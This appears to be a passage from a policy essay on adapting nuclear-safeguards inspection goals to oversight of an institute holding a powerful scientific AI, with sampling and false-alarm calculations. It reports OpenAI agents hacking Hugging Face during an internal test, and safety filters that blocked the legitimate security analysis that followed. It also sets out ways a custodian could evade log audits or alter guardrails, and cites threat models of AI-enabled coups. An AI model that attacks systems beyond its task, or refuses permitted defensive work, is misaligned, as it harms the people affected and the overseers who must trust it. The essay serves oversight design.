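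Figures from real traffic are scarcer. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a set of Anthropic's filters increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for a later version. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false alarm rates could be slightly lower. Both figures are far below the 1 to 5 per cent that the IAEA has used for its statistical tests.

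False alarm rates need to be low because the filters run so often. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are serious attempts at weapons work. A filter that caught 94.8 per cent of those attempts and had a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would flag nine or ten of them along with about 10,000 innocent conversations, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

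A developer can accept that ratio because a false alarm usually does little harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when the filter on its Fable 5 model is triggered, a less capable model answers instead. An inspector could not investigate 10,000 alarms a day as possible evidence against a custodian, and the custodian would soon have good reason to complain.

Safety filters can hinder even AI developers' legitimate work. After the July attack, according to The Record, Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. The filters did so because the team's questions resembled an attacker's. Tom's Hardware reports that the team ended the attack with help from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

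A guarded scientific AI would have this difficulty all the time. Most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with dangerous biology, so a rate of 0.05 per cent on that traffic mainly shows that the filter can recognise harmless requests, such as those for recipes or homework help. Scientists who study infections ask many questions that a weapons team might also ask. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. That figure does not show what share of honest biologists still have questions blocked by the filter.

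### Who watches the developer

These filters screen customers, and a developer can exempt people from them. Anthropic did so for some users in 2025. Exemptions are sometimes justified, because vetted researchers may need answers that the public should not get. But a custodian that wanted to misuse its AI could grant itself the same exemption.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can fail to rely on the same safeguards for its own work as for its customers. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public services would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it was not relying on them in the internal test where the attack began. Axios adds that the agents could read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an inspector who depended on the developer's monitoring tools would also have had to worry about who else had access to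 them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also had a gap, with the filters missing from about 400,000 conversations with contractors a day for eleven months. This does not mean that any contractor sought help with a weapon. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (2026) that August. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but a custodian with something to hide could have left it out.

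Outside experts examine the leading developers, within limits that the developers largely set. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had access for ten business days, worked without pay and studied whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not check whether Anthropic had applied its own thresholds correctly, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

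After the July attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they produced a 91-page analysis, longer than OpenAI's own. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning signs from earlier weeks and most of the time OpenAI took to realise that its own agents were responsible, which someone setting a timeliness goal would most want to understand.

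An outside inspector would need a standing right to see what a developer's own staff ask their most capable models on an ordinary day to detect misuse by a custodian. METR did not have that right when it tested Opus 5.5 or in its work on the July attack, which was a review of one week. Auditors or embedded evaluators could be given wider access.

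## A worked case: goals for the custodian of a scientific AI

In this example, a national research institute holds the only declared copy of a powerful scientific AI. It has promised to use the AI for peaceful science and lets an outside inspector read the log of questions and answers. To plan inspections, the inspector needs the four numbers that SAGSI identified for the IAEA: an amount, a deadline, a detection probability and a limit on false alarms.

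No such institute exists, and nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. Every input to the calculation is therefore an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Logged answers | 1,000,000 a month | Invented |
| Harmful answers a weapons project needs | 50, 5 or 1 | Invented, to show a range |
| Detection probability | 90% | The IAEA's high setting |
| False alarms | 5% chance of at least one a month | The IAEA's usual limit for a single test in 2001 |
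| Harmful answers that a reader recognises | All or half | Invented |
| Reading speed | 2 minutes an answer, 140 hours a month per reader | Invented |
| Time from the last needed answer to a usable weapon | 90 days, with other values for comparison | Invented |
| Time between audits | 7 or 30 days | Invented |
| Time to review an audit | 14 days | Invented |
| Time for governments to respond | 60 days | Invented, as in the plutonium example |

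### Five possible units

A good unit for the amount is one that an inspector can count, that can be added up across questions, and that rises with the ability to make a weapon. Kilograms of plutonium meet all three criteria, but none of the five candidate units for an AI does.

| Unit | Can an inspector count it? | Does it add up? | Does it track weapon capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-relevant answers | Yes, with expert readers | Partly, since repeats add nothing | Roughly |
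| Information released | Yes, if it means length | Yes | Hardly |
| Steps completed on an acquisition path | Yes, with an agreed list of steps | Yes, if each step counts once | Fairly well |
| Uplift | Not from a log | Not reliably | Very well |
| Computation | Approximately | Yes | Hardly |

Computation is the easiest to measure, but a small weapons project would use fewer tokens than the margin of error in the token balance. Uplift is what governments care about, whether they express it as time saved or as a better chance of success, but estimating it takes a trial, and the result depends on who receives the help. Time savings also don't simply add up. If two parts of a project run in parallel and take six and nine months, an answer that cuts two months from the shorter part doesn't make the project finish sooner.

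Information released has a precedent in differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, and a number called ε (epsilon) limits how much the figure can reveal about one person. The limits add up:

total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

With a total budget of 1, the publisher could answer 100 questions at 0.01 each and would then have to stop. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census, and officials had to decide how large the budget should be because the mathematics could not determine it.

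A cumulative budget is a good idea for a scientific AI, but it shouldn't be measured in information, because the amount of information in an answer doesn't show how much it helps a weapons team. A one-word answer that ends a year of failed experiments might help the team more than a long report of things it already knows. Adding noise to the answers would also spoil the accuracy that makes the system useful.

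The risk estimates in LawZero's proposed guardrail would be more suitable. If its threshold, α, were set at the natural logarithm of 10, the guardrail would release five answers in a row that each multiplied the odds of harm by nine. Together they would multiply the odds by about 59,000, raising a one-in-a-million danger to about 6 per cent. An added cumulative limit of the logarithm of 100 would stop the project at the third answer. However, these estimates come from the custodian's own system, so an inspector could not rely on them alone.

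Some form of running total is necessary because a user can get harmful help through many questions that each look harmless. The Scientist AI would not connect these questions itself, because Bengio and colleagues want it to answer queries without a persistent internal record of its dealings with the world, partly so that it doesn't become aware of its own situation. That may make the system safer, but it means that whoever reads the log has to connect the questions.

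### From steps to a number of answers

The best running total would count steps on an acquisition path. Experts would list the steps of a weapons project, number them from 1 to 10 and keep the list secret. The inspector could then record, for example, that the institute's answers had helped with steps 2, 5 and 6. Ten answers about step 5 would still count as one step.

Such a list would have its own weaknesses. Some steps are much harder than others, so three easy ones could matter less than one hard one. The experts might also miss a path, which is a particular risk with an AI that people value for finding what experts have missed.

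An inspector who samples a log still has to count answers, but the steps can help decide how many answers matter. Suppose a weapons team cannot complete five of the ten steps without help. The project needs 50 answers if each of those steps takes ten, or 5 if the AI can settle each step in one. A more expert team stuck on only one step might need 1. The table of assumptions uses these three values, none of which is an estimate for a real weapon.

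Setting the goal this way makes the inspector's work harder as the AI improves, because a better AI gives more complete answers, so a project needs fewer of them and the inspector has less to find. A custodian that installed an upgrade cutting the number of answers needed from 50 to 5 would make its inspector's work about eight times harder. The plutonium figure, by contrast, has stayed the same for more than forty years.

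### The time after the last answer

For an AI's answers, the conversion time can be the time the team takes to produce a usable weapon after getting the last answer it needs. The team would spend that time obtaining materials, doing laboratory work and repeating failed steps. An inspector as cautious as the IAEA would assume that the laboratory, equipment and staff were ready and that only the answers were missing.

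Nobody has published a good estimate of this interval. The 2025 trial with novices can't provide one, because a state would use specialists. The 90 days in this example could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

The inspector's longest delay is easier to calculate:

detection delay = time between audits + review time

If the AI gives a harmful answer just after an audit, the answer stays unread in the log until the next audit. Including a 14-day review, the delay could be 44 days with monthly audits or 21 days with weekly ones. As with plutonium, governments also need time to respond, which the table sets at 60 days.

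| Assumed conversion time | Time left for detection | Monthly audits (44 days) | Weekly audits (21 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 305 days | In time | In time |
| 90 days | 30 days | Too late | In time |
| 30 days | None | Too late | Too late |
| 1 day | None | Too late | Too late |

Weekly audits need not require more reading than monthly ones. An inspector who reads 4.5 per cent of each week's answers reads as many over a month as one who reads 4.5 per cent of the month's answers at the end. A timeliness goal of 21 days would therefore be reasonable for a weapon that takes 90 days of laboratory work.

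In the last row, the answer is nearly the whole weapon, as it might be for some cyberweapons. No audit could give warning in that case. Governments would have to prevent the AI from giving the answer, for example by requiring someone outside the institute to approve answers on certain subjects before they are released.

### What detection could still stop

If inspectors discover that plutonium is missing, the government can return it and the inspectors can weigh it. The institute could not return an answer from the AI in this way, because even if it deleted every copy it admitted to having, anyone who had read the answer would still remember it, and the inspector could not confirm that no other copy existed.

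Detecting misuse is useful only for preventing or preparing for what has not happened yet. The inspector could block further answers, and governments could interrupt purchases and laboratory work. Other countries could prepare, for instance by developing a treatment or fixing vulnerable software.

Blocking further answers could be very useful if the project asks its questions over several months. Suppose it needs 50 answers, gets 10 a month for five months and cannot proceed without all of them. An inspector who reads a random 4.5 per cent of the log and recognises every harmful answer has a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one from the first month. The chance rises to 75 per cent for the first three months, after which the project would still need 20 answers, and to 90 per cent for all five. These figures do not account for the delay for auditing and review.

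A project that had already obtained its last answer would be harder to deal with. The institute could stop asking questions, apologise and keep what it had learned. If it began laboratory work five years later, the log for those five years would contain no evidence of the project, and the 90 days would start only when the laboratory work did. The inspector would need to watch the relevant laboratories for much longer than any audit of the AI would last, and could never close the case as the IAEA can once it has found the missing material.

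### How many answers to read

The IAEA's sampling formula for sealed cans also works for a log, with answers in place of cans and harmful answers in place of emptied cans. If the reader recognises only half the harmful answers, the sample has to be twice as large to give the same chance of detection.

| Harmful answers in the month | To read, if the reader recognises all | Readers | To read, if the reader recognises half | Readers |
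|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45,008 | 11 | 90,015 | 22 |
| 5 | 369,043 | 88 | 738,086 | 176 |
| 1 | 900,000 | 215 | Not possible | – |

In the last case, an inspector who read the whole log would have only a 50 per cent chance of recognising the harmful answer. Hiring more readers of the same quality to sample the log would not help.

A government that took the risk seriously could afford 11 or 22 readers. But 215 readers for one institute would be about three-quarters of the number of inspectors the IAEA had for the whole world in 2021. A practical set of goals here would be a 90 per cent chance of detecting 50 harmful answers within 21 days of the last one. That takes 22 readers if they recognise half of what they should.

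The recognition rate matters as much as the sample size and is harder to know. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Although that investigation concerned a different subject, the behaviour of AI agents, a reader of a large scientific log would also be tempted to delegate the analysis.

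An inspector could measure how often readers catch harmful answers instead of guessing it. Experts would write harmful-looking test answers, and the inspectorate would mix 100 of them into the samples that readers check. If readers caught 50, the true rate for answers of that kind would probably lie between 40 and 60 per cent. The test's value would depend on how well the experts predicted what a real weapons project would ask.

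Sampling at random is also wasteful, since most answers in the log would have nothing to do with weapons. Suppose an automatic filter examined all 1,000,000 answers, caught 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. People would then have to read about 10,000 answers. If they recognised half the harmful answers that reached them, the inspector would have a 40 per cent chance of finding any given harmful answer. The chance of finding at least one would be 92 per cent for a project with 5 harmful answers and 40 per cent for a project with 1. Three readers could do this work, while random sampling would need 176.

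Those figures assume that the filter and the readers make independent mistakes, and that each answer gives them a fresh chance to detect the project. Both assumptions may be wrong. If readers don't understand a new scientific approach, they may miss all 50 answers for the same reason they missed the first. If they understood only half of all possible projects, they would have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting one, even if they read every answer and however many answers the project used. The inspectorate should therefore also read some unflagged answers at random and employ specialists from different fields.

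### Keeping false alarms rare

The institute's legitimate work would produce many answers that look suspicious. LawZero says a Scientist AI should help researchers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and both overlap with weapons work.

If every mistaken judgement led to an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month would be:

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the error rate for each harmless answer, and n is the number of answers the inspector reads. An inspector who reads all 1,000,000 answers needs an error rate of about 5 in 100 million to keep P at 5 per cent. With a sample of 45,008, the rate can be about 1 in a million. The lowest refusal rate that Anthropic has published for its filters on ordinary traffic is 0.05 per cent, or 500 in a million. A human reader is unlikely to judge a million technical answers with only one mistake.

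The inspector could relax this requirement by waiting for three suspicious answers before raising an alarm. An error rate of about 8 in a million would then be low enough. But the inspector would have to read about 103,000 answers, more than twice the original sample, to keep the 90 per cent chance of detecting 50 harmful ones. This approach doesn't work for a project that needs only one or two answers.

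A better solution is to treat a suspicious answer as the IAEA treats a gap in the accounts, as a reason to ask for an explanation. The institute could show which project had asked the question, who had approved it and what the scientists did with the answer. Explaining 500 harmless answers a month would still be a burden, but the inspector would not be accusing the institute of building a weapon. The inspector would use the word "alarm" only when the explanation failed, and the 5 per cent limit would apply to those cases.

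### What sampling the log would miss

The example has so far assumed that the custodian misuses its AI in ways the log records. A more careful custodian would avoid the log, and the 90 per cent figure would then not measure its chance of being caught.

If someone used the declared machine without logging it, the inspector would have no answers from that use to sample. To detect such use, the inspector would need a tamper-evident record of the kind Cankaya proposes, kept by equipment that the institute doesn't control. Until someone has built and tested such equipment, the inspector could say only that the log contained no sign of misuse.

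Misuse would be harder to detect if the custodian had a hidden copy of the AI on another machine, because every audit would examine the wrong machine, just as inspections in Iraq in 1990 took place at the wrong sites. A custodian who knew the chances of being caught would use the copy, and money spent on reading more of the log would be wasted.

Secret research is a different problem because the institute may have honest reasons for it. A government might use the AI to develop vaccines for its soldiers and refuse to let foreigners read the answers. If it could mark any part of the log as secret, it could hide a weapons project there too. One remedy is to keep the secret part small. If the agreement limited it to 20,000 answers a month, five readers with security clearances could read every one. The institute would have to accept those readers, and other governments would have to trust them.

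The fourth gap is that the custodian can change the guardrail's settings. The inspector can check for this with fairly little effort if the inspectorate holds an approved copy of the guardrail and the predictor, by running the logged questions through them again on a trusted computer. A released answer that the approved version would have withheld suggests that someone changed the settings. A computer can check all 1,000,000 answers this way, so no reader has to recognise the danger. Small calculation differences could produce mismatches close to the threshold, so the inspector would need to allow for them. The method also finds only departures from the approved guardrail, so it would miss a harmful answer that the approved version would itself have released.

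### Misuse from the top

The institute's leaders and the officials above them would be best placed to exploit these gaps. Writing about a related danger, the seizure of political power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that senior officials in AI projects or governments could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development and cyber offence. Forethought, the research organisation where they work, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely people to stage an AI-enabled coup.

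A leader normally needs many specialists for a weapons programme, and any of them might report it or refuse to take part. An AI that answers the hardest questions could replace some of them. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it within six months is 84 per cent. If only two know, it falls to 31 per cent. The real chances would be lower if the leader chose people for their loyalty.

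A Scientist AI only answers questions, so it could not replace laboratory staff as an AI agent with control of equipment might. If a weapon needed months of physical work, the laboratory would therefore remain a likely source of informants, and an inspector should have the right to interview its staff as well as the people who use the AI.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and sharing the most advanced systems among several stakeholders. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to increase oversight of AI projects. Shared access would help in the institute's case. If a question about certain subjects needed approval from two bodies with different leaders, a director could no longer ask it alone. The approval would also leave a record outside the director's office.

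However, each additional body with its own copy of the AI may be another custodian to inspect and another victim of theft. From a weapons inspector's point of view, sharing control of a single copy seems safer than distributing several, even if several copies would do more to prevent one faction from dominating the others.

### Who could do the inspecting

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give METR this access. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

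According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices and company computers at Anthropic. The company can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. These are much better terms than METR had for its ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5. Customer data remains off limits, though, and if the same rule applied at the institute, the inspector could not read users' questions.

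Anthropic also gives the least access to the evaluator whose speciality is closest to weapons inspection. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, with a narrow task and no right to publish without approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

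OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons such as security or intellectual property. OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo's team may interview.

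The rule on interviews would matter most if the custodian misused the AI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who suspected the director of running a weapons project would be very unlikely to accept that condition. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

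The assessors are also looking for misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by its custodian. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other assignments, which cover subjects such as alignment and monitoring. These risks are serious, but a custodian that misused a perfectly obedient AI could pass every test.

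Even with the right assignment, six people would be too few for the institute's log. At two minutes an answer, they could read 25,200 answers a month. If they recognised half the harmful answers they read, they would have a 47 per cent chance of detecting a project of 50 answers and a 6 per cent chance of detecting one of 5.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, includes a role for an outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls should cover biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. However, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the controls. It is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign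 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Under the accord, the auditor would check whether the controls work as intended. The institute's controls might work perfectly against thieves, customers and junior staff but exempt the director, so the auditor would also have to examine any exemptions.

An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, has an advantage over a voluntary accord because a company can't simply withdraw from it. But it is a less promising model for a custodian that belongs to a national government or is in another country, because a US state's law would have little force over either.

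Money is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An inspector for the institute should meet that standard too, and several governments should fund it, as they do the IAEA.

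No existing arrangement would be adequate as it stands. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest because it has continuing access and can publish without the company's approval. To serve as the institute's inspector, such a team would also need the right to read the log, interview anyone in private and visit laboratories. Apollo Research has secured another right worth copying, the freedom to explain in public what it could not examine. The IAEA used a similar freedom when it told governments what it could no longer verify in Iran.

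### Whether to publish a number

The best argument for numerical goals is that they force governments to decide what they are paying for. From the figures above, a finance ministry could see that detecting 50 harmful answers by random sampling takes 22 readers, that detecting 5 takes 176, and that a good filter might do more than another hundred readers. An instruction to monitor the institute "closely" would not allow these comparisons.

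Goals would also make the inspector accountable. If audits are due every week and the institute turns away the readers for a month, everyone can see that the inspector has missed a deadline. The inspector can then demand access without accusing anyone of making a weapon, as the IAEA did with Iran in July 2025. Failures that were the inspector's own fault would also be visible if someone published them.

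Deterrence is a weaker but still reasonable argument. A director who expects a 90 per cent chance of exposure within three weeks may decide not to start, provided there is no safer route than using the logged system.

The calculation, however, is much more precise than its inputs. The figure of 45,008 depends on a guess that a project needs 50 answers. If the true number is somewhere between 10 and 100, the inspector could need to read as many as 205,672 answers or as few as 22,763. Sceptics could fairly say that this ninefold range is too wide to plan with, and that a government might quote "90 per cent" to reassure the public when it applied only to harmful answers that the institute had logged and the readers could recognise.

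Publishing the range and the assumptions along with the goal would partly answer this objection. The goal would also need a name that limited its meaning, such as "chance of finding logged misuse", and a new review whenever the institute upgraded its AI. Calling the numbers provisional would not be enough, because SAGSI's values were provisional in 1977 and most of them are still in the glossary, which the IAEA says has no legal status.

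The institute might also treat the goal as an allowance and regard 49 harmful answers as acceptable. The IAEA has always rejected that reading of the 8 kilograms, and the institute's agreement would have to reject it in writing. It would have to say that a single harmful answer breaks the institute's promise, even if inspectors use the figure of 50 to plan their work.
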